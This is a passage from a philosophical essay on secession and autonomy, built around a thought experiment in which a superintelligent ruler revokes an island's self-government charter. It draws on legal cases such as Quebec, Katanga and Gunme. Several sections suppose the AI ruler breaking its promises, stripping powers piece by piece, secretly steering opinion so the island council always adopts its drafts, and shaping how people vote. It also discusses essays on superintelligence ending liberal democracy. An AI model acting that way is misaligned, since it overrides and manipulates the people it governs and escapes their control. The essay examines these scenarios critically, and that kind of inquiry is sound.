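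Germann and Sambanis (2020), in *Political Exclusion, Lost Autonomy, and Escalating Conflict over Self-Determination*, studied separately when groups start making peaceful demands for self-rule and when those demands turn into war. Their data cover 464 movements in 120 countries from 1946 to 2012, and two thirds of these movements never became violent. They matched 289 of the movements to a larger set of ethnic groups so they could also study groups that made no demands. The table gives the raw yearly rates.

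| Situation of the group | Starts a peaceful separatist claim | Existing peaceful claim turns violent |
|---|---|---|
| Lost autonomy in the past two years | 7.6% (13 of 171) | 20.3% (14 of 69) |
| Did not lose autonomy in the past two years | 0.8% (179 of 23,516) | 2.2% (145 of 6,616) |
| Has no place in the central government | 1.0% (157 of 15,160) | 2.5% (132 of 5,200) |
| Has a place in the central government | 0.4% (35 of 8,527) | 1.8% (27 of 1,485) |

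Adjusting for other factors hardly changed the first comparison. A recent loss of autonomy raised the yearly chance of a new peaceful claim from 0.8 to 7 per cent, and the chance that an existing claim turned violent from 2 to 12 per cent. The rise in violence was smaller and less certain when Germann and Sambanis counted only first outbreaks. Losses as far back as 1800 still made peaceful claims more likely, but had no clear link to violence. Exclusion from the central government was more consistently linked to violence than to new claims, perhaps because excluded groups often want a place in the government more than they want to leave.

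The figures for recent losses are based on a few dozen events, and Germann and Sambanis don't claim to have shown causation. They also count conquered states and groups cut off from their homeland by a border change, so their results are not estimates of what happens when a state breaks an agreement.

Even better figures on support for independence could not show that secession was justified. Support surged in Catalonia after Spain's Constitutional Court struck down parts of the region's autonomy statute in 2010, while Italian encroachments on South Tyrol's autonomy produced no comparable surge. That difference is poor evidence about which region suffered the greater wrong. If a superintelligence revoked the islanders' charter so tactfully that nobody protested, it would still have broken its promise.

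### The ruler's excuses

The ruler might argue that circumstances have changed, and that a charter written for a few fishing villages no longer suits the island. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets states leave treaties on similar grounds, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of the agreement, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. A charter isn't a treaty, but these are reasonable conditions for any long-term promise. The ruler's skill at running schools does not meet them, because it was already a superintelligence when it confirmed the charter and could easily have foreseen that it would sometimes know better than the islanders.

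Change can still be a good reason to revise a charter. *Nationalism, Secessionism, and Autonomy* compares Catalonia and Scotland, where autonomy did not change during key periods, with Flanders and South Tyrol, where it kept evolving. It concludes that strong secessionism is much less likely where autonomy adjusts to a community's changing identity, interests and circumstances than where it is a final settlement. This gives the ruler a reason to keep renegotiating the charter with the islanders, but not to replace negotiation with its own view of what they need.

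The ruler might instead admit that confirming the charter was a mistake. But people have to keep many promises they regret, and a man who sells his house too cheaply can't take it back. The excuse is stronger if the islanders obtained the promise by fraud, or if the ruler promised something nobody may promise, such as tolerating slavery. Admitting the mistake also weakens the ruler's claim to superior judgment. If it misjudged the charter when it confirmed it, the islanders may reasonably wonder whether it is misjudging the revocation now.

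A person who receives a promise can release the one who made it, so the ruler might argue that the islanders' idealized selves would release it from its promise. But the actual islanders haven't done so, which is the same problem that idealized consent has in general. Even governments that broke autonomy agreements by force have usually sought a release from actual people. Serbia obtained a vote from Kosovo's assembly, and Ethiopia the acquiescence of Eritrea's assembly.

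India ended the special autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir in 2019. The procedure required the agreement of the state's own government, but Kashmir was under direct rule at the time, so India used the agreement of a governor it had appointed. Germann and Sambanis mention the protests and violence that followed. A superintelligence would be in much the same position if it consulted its own model of the islanders instead of the islanders themselves.

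The best excuse for breaking the promise is that keeping it would harm people inside the territory. The islanders can't use a charter to authorise injuries to their children or neighbours, and the ruler had no power to promise that they could. But, as with the scarring rite, the ruler should stop the harm and leave the rest of their self-government alone. If island courts give daughters half the inheritance of sons, the ruler can correct that rule without taking over the courts. Siroky and Cuffe note that Serbs resented discrimination by Kosovo's local government as well as the extent of its autonomy. Some of those complaints may have been fair, and Serbia could have answered them with courts that protected Serbs, without ending university teaching in Albanian. If the only people at risk are adults who accept the risk, the ruler must again defend paternalism, in an area where it had promised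 not to practise it.

### Keeping a promise only when keeping it is best

All these excuses may reflect a simpler policy of doing whatever is best, even if that means breaking a promise. Suppose the island council makes 100 decisions a year about schools, and the ruler would have made 90 of them the same way. If the ruler honours the charter only when it agrees with the council, the council gets its way on those 90 and loses the 10 where the charter would have made a difference.

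The ruler could answer that it also counts the distress and mistrust that a broken promise causes. If a breach would do five units of harm through lost trust, the ruler will tolerate any council mistake that does less than five units of harm. This gives the charter some value, but less as the ruler gets better at managing people. A ruler that can hide a breach, or persuade everyone to welcome it, loses no trust and has no such reason to keep its word.

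The philosopher W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that one should keep a promise even if breaking it would produce slightly more good, such as 1,001 units instead of 1,000, though a great enough benefit could justify breaking it. A ruler that agreed with Ross would suspend a charter granting self-government to stop a plague, but not to raise mathematics scores.

Some people doubt that a superintelligence should have binding rules at all. The online essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that no president, army or legislature could make such a system obey. Constitutional government would then survive only if whoever controlled the system, or the system itself, allowed it. Its author considers building a system that would protect liberal democracy whatever anyone ordered, but warns that people could not fix a mistake in a rule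 that the system refused to give up. Locking in liberal democracy would also prevent people from adopting any better form of government they might discover.

A reader replying to the essay went further, arguing that rules exist largely because people can't trust governments, and that every fixed rule sometimes gives a bad result. The reader said a benevolent superintelligence could do what is best in each case, and people who were unsure what it allowed could ask it.

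This argument works well against many rules, since a ruler that could judge every driver and every bend would hardly need a uniform speed limit, but it is much weaker against a charter. A woman deciding whether to spend six years training to teach in the island's language needs to know what the ruler will allow when she finishes, and an answer that may change next month is little use to her. A charter is also mainly meant to settle who makes decisions, rather than to improve them. The philosopher David Owens argues that people value promises partly because a promise gives them authority over what someone else does. The islanders had that authority over their ruler in three areas of life, and they lost it even if the ruler now decides more wisely than they did.

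The worry about rules that nobody can repair is also less serious here. The islanders can release the ruler from the charter, or agree to amend it, whenever they find a mistake. They may miss a mistake that the ruler sees, but most of the harm then falls on the people who chose to keep the power, and the ruler can still step in to protect anyone they injure.

### Three ways to end self-rule

In the plainest version of (c), the ruler announces that the charter is void, so the islanders know when the breach happened and who did it. If they object and the ruler still refuses to restore the charter, this is a persistent breach of the kind Buchanan lists. Governing well afterwards doesn't cure it, just as a man who takes his neighbour's car doesn't gain a right to it by maintaining it better than she did. Someone who holds the strict remedial theory can still deny that the breach justifies secession,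 but must say the same of every broken autonomy agreement, including Kosovo's before the war.

The ruler might end self-government without ever revoking the charter. If the charter lists forty powers and the ruler takes over one every six months, none will be left after twenty years, even if there was a decent reason each time. The ruler might take the school buildings after a fire, teacher training during a shortage, and examinations after a cheating scandal. Ethiopia removed Eritrea's autonomy piece by piece in about ten years. Kashmir lost much of its autonomy through decades of orders extending Indian law to it, long before India formally ended its special status.

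No single exception on the island would justify secession. The islanders can nevertheless measure their total loss more easily than people facing hundreds of scattered bans, because they have a written list of powers to check it against. But counting can mislead them, because a council that keeps thirty-five powers but loses control of its budget and appointments may not be able to use those it keeps. If the link between recent losses and new demands holds here, removing powers gradually may also provoke less protest than openly revoking them, even when the total loss is the same.

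The ruler could also leave all forty powers in place but make them useless. Siroky and Cuffe classify Tibet as having lost its autonomy, although China calls it an autonomous region, because Beijing brings in administrators from elsewhere and claims the right to approve the next Dalai Lama. They add that Tibet arguably has less autonomy than Shanghai, which has no such title. A superintelligence could be subtler. A commenter on *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* thought it could steer public opinion to any result it liked without breaking a law. The island council might then debate freely every week and still always adopt the ruler's draft.

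This kind of breach is the hardest to prove, since the council may agree with the ruler because the drafts are good. The islanders could check whether the council has ever rejected a draft and, if so, whether the ruler carried out the council's decision. If the council has never rejected one, they could ask the ruler to stop sending drafts for a few years and see what the council does. A refusal would give them good reason for suspicion.

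### A charter with an emergency clause

Suppose the charter had always included an emergency clause that lets the ruler take over certain listed powers for sixty days during an epidemic, an invasion or a natural disaster. Only the island council can extend the period. The ruler may close places of worship to stop an infection from spreading, but it may never decide what people worship. If the ruler closes the schools for sixty days during an epidemic, it keeps its promise, because the living islanders agreed to the exception in advance. Nobody has to guess what their idealized selves would accept. Without the clause, the same closure would be a breach, though perhaps an excusable one.

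Spain's 1978 constitution, which about nine in ten Catalan voters approved, lets the central government compel a region to meet its obligations if the Senate consents. The government used this power in October 2017, after Catalonia's parliament declared independence. It dismissed the regional government and ruled directly until a new one took office in June 2018. Many Catalans were furious, and lawyers disputed whether the clause allowed the dismissals, but the power itself had been in the constitution for nearly forty years. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 had no clause allowing the British government to suspend Northern Ireland's new assembly. The British Parliament created that power in 2000, and the Irish government objected that it lay outside the agreement. The British government may have had good reasons for the suspensions that followed, including one from 2002 to 2007, but it could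 not say that both sides had agreed to the power beforehand.

An emergency clause protects the islanders only if it is narrow. If the ruler could step in whenever their welfare required it, they would have only the powers it wanted them to have. Naming the emergencies helps, but only the superintelligence might be able to detect a new virus, and the islanders might have to take its word that one existed. The time limit is more useful because they can check whether the council has its powers back on the sixty-first day without understanding the ruler's reasons.

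## Secession, reform or autonomy: which remedy fits, and who decides

Even if the islanders prove a grievance, the right remedy is still an open question. A tenant whose roof leaks may deserve a repair, a refund or release from the lease, depending on how bad the leak is and how often the landlord has promised to fix it. The islanders might likewise deserve compensation, the return of their charter, a veto over laws on their religion, or independence. Remedial theories allow independence only as a last resort, so someone has to decide when the other remedies have failed.

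### When everyone suffers the same wrong

Remedial theories model secession on revolution, and a revolution normally replaces a government for everybody. If a superintelligence took over the whole world without asking, eight billion people would share the islanders' complaint about the takeover. The obvious remedy would be a government that answers to all of them. The islanders might make that reform harder to achieve by leaving, because those who stayed would lose two million allies.

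An injustice doesn't have to single out a group to justify that group's secession. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on secession describes secession as a last resort against injustices that a state has done to the aspiring secessionists. Under that description, they must be victims of the injustice, but others can be too. A man may escape from a prison that holds him unjustly even if it holds others unjustly as well. Whether others share the wrong matters mainly because, if they do, reform for everyone is usually available as a better remedy, and a group that could get reform has not reached its last resort.

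If the rest of humanity adored the superintelligence and refused for generations to join any campaign against it, the islanders could say they had tried reform and failed. They would still need to show that the injustice was grave.

A group may also have its own claim in addition to the shared one. Russians and Estonians both lived for decades without free elections, but Estonians could add that the Soviet Union had annexed their country. The islanders can add that the ruler broke a promise of self-government that it had made to them but not to the mainlanders.

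A rule that applies to everyone can also harm one group more than others. If the ruler taught every child on earth in the mainland's language, mainland families would lose nothing, but the islanders would lose their schools. We should therefore compare how much each group loses, even if the law never names the island. By that standard, closing the schools and revoking the charter single out the islanders, but the takeover does not. The diving ban might also single them out if hardly anyone else dives.

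### Quebec, Katanga and Southern Cameroon

Courts and commissions have considered similar questions about ordinary states. In 1995 Quebec's voters came within about one percentage point of choosing sovereignty, and the Canadian government then asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether the province could leave unilaterally. *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998) held that it could not, under either Canadian or international law. Peoples normally exercise self-determination inside an existing state, by pursuing their own political, economic, social and cultural development. The court accepted that colonies and peoples under foreign subjugation may choose independence. It added a possible third case, in which a state blocks a people from any meaningful self-determination within its borders, but said international law had not clearly accepted this.

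The court did not have to decide, because Quebec was not close to the third case. A Quebecer had been prime minister for nearly 40 of the previous 50 years. The islanders come much closer, because they have no access to government. But the court had in mind a state that shuts out a "definable group", and it had no reason to consider one that shuts out everybody.

The ruling also held that if a clear majority of Quebecers voted to leave in answer to a clear question, the rest of Canada would have a constitutional duty to negotiate. The court did not require Quebecers to prove an injustice first, and it did not promise that the talks would end in independence. Under a similar rule, a clear vote by the islanders would oblige the superintelligence to negotiate, without their having to prove that it had mistreated them.

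The court drew partly on a clause in the UN General Assembly's 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations. The clause protects the territory of states that have a government "representing the whole people belonging to the territory" without distinction of race, creed or colour. Some lawyers infer that a state without such a government loses the protection. If the clause requires representation, a state governed by the superintelligence would lose it, since the superintelligence represents nobody. If the clause is only about discrimination, the state might keep its protection as long as the superintelligence excluded everyone equally. The state would lose protection on either reading if the superintelligence closed one people's temples and left other people's open, because that is a distinction of creed.

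In *Katangese Peoples' Congress v. Zaire* (1995), the president of the Katangese Peoples' Congress asked the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights to recognise the independence of Katanga, then a province of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo). He alleged no specific violation of rights except the denial of self-determination itself. The commission replied that a people can exercise self-determination through independence, federalism, local government or any other arrangement that suits its wishes and respects principles such as territorial integrity. It had seen no evidence of violations serious enough to call Zaire's borders into question, or that Zaire denied the Katangese a part in government. It therefore concluded that Katanga had to choose an arrangement that kept Zaire's borders intact.

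That wording leaves open whether a people can secede after proving only one of the two conditions. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights faced this question in *Gunme v. Cameroon* (2009). Southern Cameroon, a mostly English-speaking territory that Britain had administered, joined French-speaking Cameroon in 1961. The commission accepted that Southern Cameroon's inhabitants are a people, partly because they see themselves as one. It also found that Cameroon had violated ten articles of the African Charter, including those on life, fair trial, assembly and the equality of peoples. But it read its Katanga decision as requiring grave violations "coupled with" a denial of participation, and Southern Cameroonians had members in the national assembly, at least through an opposition party, so it concluded that they could not secede.

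The commission's reasoning is not entirely consistent. It set out conditions for secession and then wrote that the charter does not recognise secession as a form of self-determination, although in 1995 it had put independence first on its list of such forms. The two-part test is still useful for the island because it separates complaints that are easy to confuse. The takeover alone meets only the condition about participation. Closing the temples by force would probably also meet the condition about grave violations. If the ruler had closed the temples but given the islanders seats in a parliament that could do nothing about it, they might have had to stay under the reasoning in *Gunme*, which is a good reason to ask what representatives can achieve.

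Neither African decision addresses whether a people can complain of an exclusion from government that it shares with the rest of the country. Mobutu Sese Seko, who had taken power in a coup in 1965, still ruled Zaire in 1992, so most Zaireans had little say in government. The commission noted that the case was about the Katangese, not all Zaireans, but the Katangese had given it no evidence on participation.

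International law is unsettled on whether there is a remedial right to secede. The International Court of Justice could have addressed the question in 2010, when it advised on Kosovo's declaration of independence. *An Analysis of the ICJ's Advisory Opinion* (2010) explains that the court read the question put to it narrowly and treated remedial secession as outside it. Meester (2016) notes that states have seldom acted on such a right, though eleven of them supported it in their submissions on Kosovo. A lawyer for the islanders could therefore make a respectable argument for a right to secede, but could not promise them that the law supports it.

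### What each remedy would repair

Secession is a last resort only if lesser remedies would not work, and which ones would work depends on what the ruler did.

| What the ruler did | Restored self-government | A veto for the islanders | Compensation | Secession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned deep diving | Works if the charter covers such rules | Works, though exempting trained divers is simpler | Helps instructors and boat owners | Out of proportion |
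| Closed the schools and rites | Reopens them, if teachers and speakers are still alive | Prevents a second closure | Pays for rebuilding but can't replace lost speakers | Fits if the ruler refuses to reopen them or closes them again |
| Revoked the charter | Gives back what the ruler took | Protects the charter from later changes | Covers past losses but not lost authority | Fits if the ruler refuses or keeps breaking its word |
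| Took over the government | Covers only the matters in the charter | Blocks bad laws but doesn't let people make good ones | Misses the point | Fits only if a government answerable to everyone is impossible |

Compensation is the weakest remedy for most of these wrongs. In *Gunme* the commission recommended it for companies that had lost business because banks had discriminated against them, which was a financial loss. But money would not restore what a priest loses when a temple is shut for ten years. A superintelligence that offered to make every islander rich would have misunderstood their complaint if they still wanted their schools.

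A veto can be a good remedy for people who cannot follow their ruler's reasoning. The islanders would only have to recognise and reject unwanted laws about their worship or language, not design policies as clever as the ruler's. But a veto protects only against new measures, so the ruler would first have to undo the closures.

Restoring self-government best fits the broken promise, but the islanders have had that promise before. The ruler revoked the charter once for their own good, and it may do so again if it decides they would be better off without it. No theory specifies how many times a people must accept the same promise before it may secede. It seems fair to expect the islanders to ask for the charter back and to accept it if it comes with a new safeguard, such as a veto or an outside judge, but they would not have to accept the old charter unchanged.

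They also need not keep asking forever. Southern Cameroonians held two large conferences, in 1993 and 1994, and put constitutional proposals to the government. After the government ignored them, their organisations turned to secession. In 2009 the commission found that the constitution Cameroon then adopted had not met their demands. It still told the two leading organisations to give up secessionism and become political parties, told the government to talk to them, and offered to mediate. A separatist war began in 2017 and has killed thousands of people. The war doesn't prove that secession would have been right in 2009, but talks are a remedy only if the stronger side takes part.

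An independent island would still depend on the superintelligence's restraint, much as it did under the charter. A new state usually becomes safer by gaining an army, allies and a border that other countries respect, but none of these would stop a superintelligence that changed its mind. If it cannot keep a charter, there is little reason to expect it to respect a border.

Independence would have two advantages over autonomy under a charter. The ruler would no longer run the island's harbour, taxes or police, so it would have fewer chances to take over one small power after another. And anyone can see an invasion, whereas islanders may argue for years about whether a new rule on teacher training breaches their charter. But these advantages are smaller than the ones Estonia gained by leaving the Soviet Union.

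### Minorities that always lose

A permanent minority that will always lose on what matters most to it might claim a right to leave without proving any injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry connects this claim to Stilz's view that a legitimate state must reflect, or at least be consistent with, the shared will of its people. If a group rejects the basic purpose of a state's institutions, it does not share that will, and the state's rule over it may be illegitimate.

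Even so, to justify secession the group must also show that it has a right to land, that it needs a whole state rather than wide powers inside one, and that it should have the land it already lives on. The last point is not obvious. After the Second World War some people proposed carving a Jewish state out of Germany, arguing that those who owed the debt should supply the territory. An international body could in principle offer a permanent minority a home elsewhere, although the islanders, whose rites are tied to particular places, would have good reason to refuse.

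The islanders are an unusual kind of permanent minority, because they are the majority on the island and the ruler never holds a vote. The ruler overrides their present opinion whenever it conflicts with what the ruler predicts they would think on reflection. To prevail, they would have to change that prediction, whereas a religious minority in a democracy can at least try to convert its neighbours.

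Stilz's usual remedy for lasting alienation is more self-government inside the state. This is sensible for most minorities, since a regional parliament may give them nearly everything they want at much less risk. But the state has already granted the islanders self-government and then revoked it. Restoring the charter is still the first thing to try, but the islanders could now claim injustice as well as alienation, and Stilz requires injustice before secession. If nobody would die in the break-up, Stilz's main reason for limiting them to self-government inside the state would also be much weaker.

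### How much injustice, at what risk

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry argues that the injustice a group has to prove should depend on how dangerous its departure would be, and that all the leading theories neglect this because they are attempts to define one right to secede that holds everywhere.

It contrasts Croatia's secession from Yugoslavia with Norway's from Sweden in 1905. Croats and Serbs had killed one another in large numbers during the Second World War. When Croatia declared independence without committing itself to rights for its Serb minority, leaders who wanted a Greater Serbia easily mobilised people who remembered those massacres, and war followed. Norway left peacefully. Its parliament unilaterally declared the union with Sweden dissolved, Norwegians voted overwhelmingly in favour, and the two governments negotiated the terms. It would have been unreasonable for Sweden to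 insist that Norwegians first prove grave oppression.

The entry concludes that remedial theories work better when secession is high-risk, and choice theories such as Wellman's when it is low-risk. If secession might start a regional war, only something like a need for self-defence can justify it. If it might start a nuclear war, even extreme injustice may not be enough. Where hardly anyone is likely to suffer, a group may have a right to its own state even if it has suffered no injustice.

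The risk of war can change which grievances justify secession. If a secession has a one in ten chance of starting a war that would kill 50,000 people, the expected death toll is 5,000. Hardly anyone would accept that toll to reopen some schools, though people might accept it to stop a massacre. If the chance of war is one in 10,000, the expected toll falls to five, and reopening the schools begins to look like a sufficient reason.

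Philosophers disagree about how a high risk defeats a claim to secede. Wellman could say that the right exists but the danger outweighs it. A remedial theorist would reply that a claim-right exists only if others have a duty not to interfere, and that nobody has a duty to stand by while a group starts a war, so there is no right to outweigh. If the islanders do have a right, the ruler owes them something for blocking it, perhaps wider self-government and reconsideration of their claim when the danger has passed, whereas it may owe them nothing if they have no right.

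A superintelligence could probably make the island's departure very safe. It could police the border, keep medicine flowing, divide the public debt fairly and restrain violent people on both sides. On the risk-based view, these abilities weaken its case for refusing secession, because the islanders need to prove less injustice when violence is less likely. An incompetent government could honestly object that it feared mass violence, but a ruler that could reduce the danger almost to nothing might have to let the islanders go on a majority vote.

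The ruler should not be able to strengthen its case against secession by warning that it would resist and that resistance would be dangerous. If such threats counted, the most violent governments would have the best title to their territory. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry doesn't say how to treat danger that comes from the state itself, although it makes some allowance for secessionists whom the state is already treating violently. A reasonable rule would count against secession only the harm that would remain if the ruler did its best to prevent it.

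Secession might still cause some harm. An epidemic could start on an island that had left the ruler's health service, or the new government might bring back the scarring of children. The islanders could reduce the first danger by keeping a treaty on disease control, and the second by accepting outside inspection. Other regions might also copy them, and the hundredth departure could be more dangerous than the first. The entry takes precedent seriously in today's world, which has no impartial body to tell justified secessions from unjustified ones. A superintelligence that could manage one peaceful departure could perhaps manage a hundred, but it would have to consider them together.

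Weltman's *A Cosmopolitan Instrumentalist Theory of Secession* makes the right to secede depend much more on results. On his theory, a group may secede only if the new border would make the world more just. A colony therefore has no right to independence if leaving would not promote justice. California has suffered no grave injustice, but it might have a right to leave the United States if it then opened its border to migrants. Weltman admits that this makes the right to secede almost "toothless", because a group has no such right whenever leaving would not improve things.

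Under his theory, the superintelligence could argue that the islanders' departure would leave the world slightly less just, and since it is usually right, they would have trouble answering. But the comparison should include every way of governing the island. If the world would be more just with the island independent than with its schools shut, the superintelligence cannot block independence by pointing to an even better policy unless it adopts that policy.

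### Parents and grown children

Wellman offers an argument for letting the islanders secede that does not depend on risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, his *Rights and Resistance* (2025) compares a state's authority with a parent's. Parents have authority over a child while they are willing and able to do what parents should, and only as far as the child needs it. They may decide much more for a five-year-old than for a sixteen-year-old, and nothing for an adult. A state may likewise lose its claim over a region that has become able to govern itself, even if the state has done nothing wrong.

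A woman of thirty may move out once she can run her own life tolerably well, even if her mother is wiser and a brilliant financial adviser. A superintelligence would therefore misread the analogy if it replied that the islanders will always be children beside it. On Wellman's view, they have to show that they could protect basic rights and keep order, even if they couldn't match the ruler's hospitals. Two million people who have already run their own schools and local courts could probably do that.

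The islanders might fail the test if the ruler had done everything else for them for fifty years. A parent who never let a son cook or handle money could hardly use his helplessness as a reason to keep him at home without at least starting to teach him. The ruler might likewise have to train judges, nurses and engineers before the islanders left, and it would be acting badly if it refused and then used the shortage as a reason to keep them.

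The analogy leaves out territory, which matters to remedial theorists. Grown children who leave home don't take part of the house with them, but the islanders want to keep the island. Wellman again answers that a state may keep only the land it needs to do its job, a claim remedial theorists reject.

Wellman also uses divorce to explain what a departing region may owe. A rich spouse may leave a poor one but may still have to support them. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry objects that courts enforce such payments after a divorce, while nobody can make a new state keep sending money to the old one. A superintelligence could enforce the payments or make them unnecessary, so this objection is weaker on the island than in Catalonia.

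### Judging one's own case

Someone has to apply all these tests. If the ruler decides whether it has committed a grave injustice, whether reform has failed and how dangerous secession would be, it is judging its own case. Ordinary governments do this too, but their critics can usually understand the evidence. The islanders may be unable to check the ruler's reasoning, for the reasons Rost gives, and even if they assume it is usually right, they can't infer that it is right this time.

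The islanders, too, would be judging their own case, and they might exaggerate their injuries or overlook the interests of neighbours who want them to stay. They also have to show who speaks for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls this the problem of authentic voice, and notes that no theory of secession has settled how large a majority it takes for a group to decide to leave. The Canadian court left politicians to judge what counts as a clear majority on a clear question.

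This problem is worse on the island, because the ruler may have shaped the opinions that a vote would measure. It could have spent years making the islanders content, so that 80 per cent vote to stay. It could also have made them want to leave, perhaps because it had decided they would be better off alone. An independence movement can manipulate people too, but it has far less power to do so. A vote to leave, against everything the ruler had said, would be fairly good evidence of what the islanders wanted, but a vote to stay would be much harder to interpret.

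Some precautions would help limit the ruler's influence on the vote. The ruler could publish its case once, in plain language, and then keep quiet for several months before the vote. People could count the ballots by hand. If the ruler does not govern everywhere, islanders abroad could debate the question in places the ruler had not influenced. None of this would undo decades of subtle persuasion, and only the ruler would know whether that persuasion had happened.

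The supermajorities and waiting periods that Buchanan recommends work less well when the ruler is a superintelligence. If 1.4 million islanders vote and independence needs two thirds, fewer than 470,000 votes are enough to block it, and the ruler's side can most easily win over that many. A waiting period gives angry voters time to calm down, but it also gives a superintelligence more time to persuade them. If the schools stay shut during a ten-year wait, a generation of children will grow up without the language.

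One could keep the hurdles but change how they work. The ruler could reopen the schools as soon as a petition reached a certain size, much as a court may halt a demolition until it has heard the case. Two votes two years apart, each needing 55 per cent, would test whether the wish to leave lasts, without letting a third of the voters decide for everyone. A government that had granted a charter and kept to it could fairly ask for a larger majority than one that had broken its promises.

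An outside arbitrator would be a better judge than either party. It could be a panel of judges from other countries, if the superintelligence governs only one state. The arbitrators could decide narrow factual questions, such as whether the charter is in force, whether the temples are open, and whether the islanders asked for redress and what reply they got. They would not have to decide whether the ruler was right about human flourishing. A ruler confident in its case should be willing to agree in advance to let the islanders secede if it lost on these questions.

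If the superintelligence rules the whole world, no arbitrator would be outside its rule. People might appoint another AI system to check its arguments, but this would help only if that system were independent and the islanders had better reason to trust it than the ruler. Arbitrators also need someone to carry out their decisions. The African commission asked Cameroon to report on its recommendations within 180 days, but it could not make Cameroon follow them. A ruling against a superintelligence would take effect only if the superintelligence obeyed it.

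According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Buchanan's recent work makes the right to secede depend on whether existing institutions can manage the risks. Good institutions for judging secession claims could therefore widen the range of cases in which a group may leave, because an impartial judge would make it safer to let some groups go without encouraging all the others to follow.

The judge would also have to protect people on the island who want to stay in the larger state. They might deserve dual citizenship, or compensation if new property laws cost them money. The judge could rule separately on the islanders' right to break away and their claim to recognition as a state. The entry suggests making recognition conditional on guarantees for minorities. Even if the islanders lost their case, the ruler would not automatically be entitled to hold them by force, because leaving can be wrong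 without being serious enough to justify violence.

### Whether a right to leave would restrain the ruler

If a ruler is assumed to be benevolent, no threat of secession is needed to make it behave well. But people living under a real superintelligent ruler could not be certain that it was benevolent, so they would want to know whether threatening to secede would make it behave well.

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models a superintelligence that cares nothing for people and wants their goods, such as zinc. Thompson finds that the worst outcome for humanity occurs only when people cannot punish the system, they have nowhere else to go, and the system cares too little about the future.

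When rival superintelligences control neighbouring areas, people can move some of their production to one that takes less. The local system can then take everything now, which earns it *S*, and collect only a small amount *s* in each later period because people have fled. Or it can skim a moderate amount *T* every period, and people stay. It weighs each period's income by a factor *δ* relative to the one before, where a *δ* close to 1 means great patience. Skimming pays if

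*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With *S* = 10, *T* = 6 and *s* = 2, a system will skim if its *δ* is at least 0.5, and a less patient system will take everything.

When a single superintelligence has no rivals, people cannot leave. The condition for restraint has the same form as when they can, but for a different reason. Taking everything now gives people less reason to produce later, so a patient ruler taxes them moderately. In the model, being able to leave matters most when the ruler is impatient. People who can flee suffer one disastrous period and smaller losses afterwards, while people who are trapped keep losing everything.

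In Thompson's version of exit, people emigrate and take their productive capacity with them, rather than seceding with territory. This works because another superintelligence is strong enough to keep the first one out. An independent island without such a protector would still be within the first one's reach. A formal right to secede therefore adds little if one superintelligence has a world monopoly. It could add a great deal if there were several, and the islanders could place themselves under a different one or a rival had agreed to guarantee their border.

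The model also depends on the ruler wanting something the islanders produce. A superintelligence that wants only their welfare loses no income when they leave, so the threat of exit can't influence it in this way. It might still learn from their attempt to leave. If a benevolent ruler believed the islanders would come to be glad it had closed their schools, but 70 per cent of them voted twice to leave because of the closure, it would have a reason to check its forecast.
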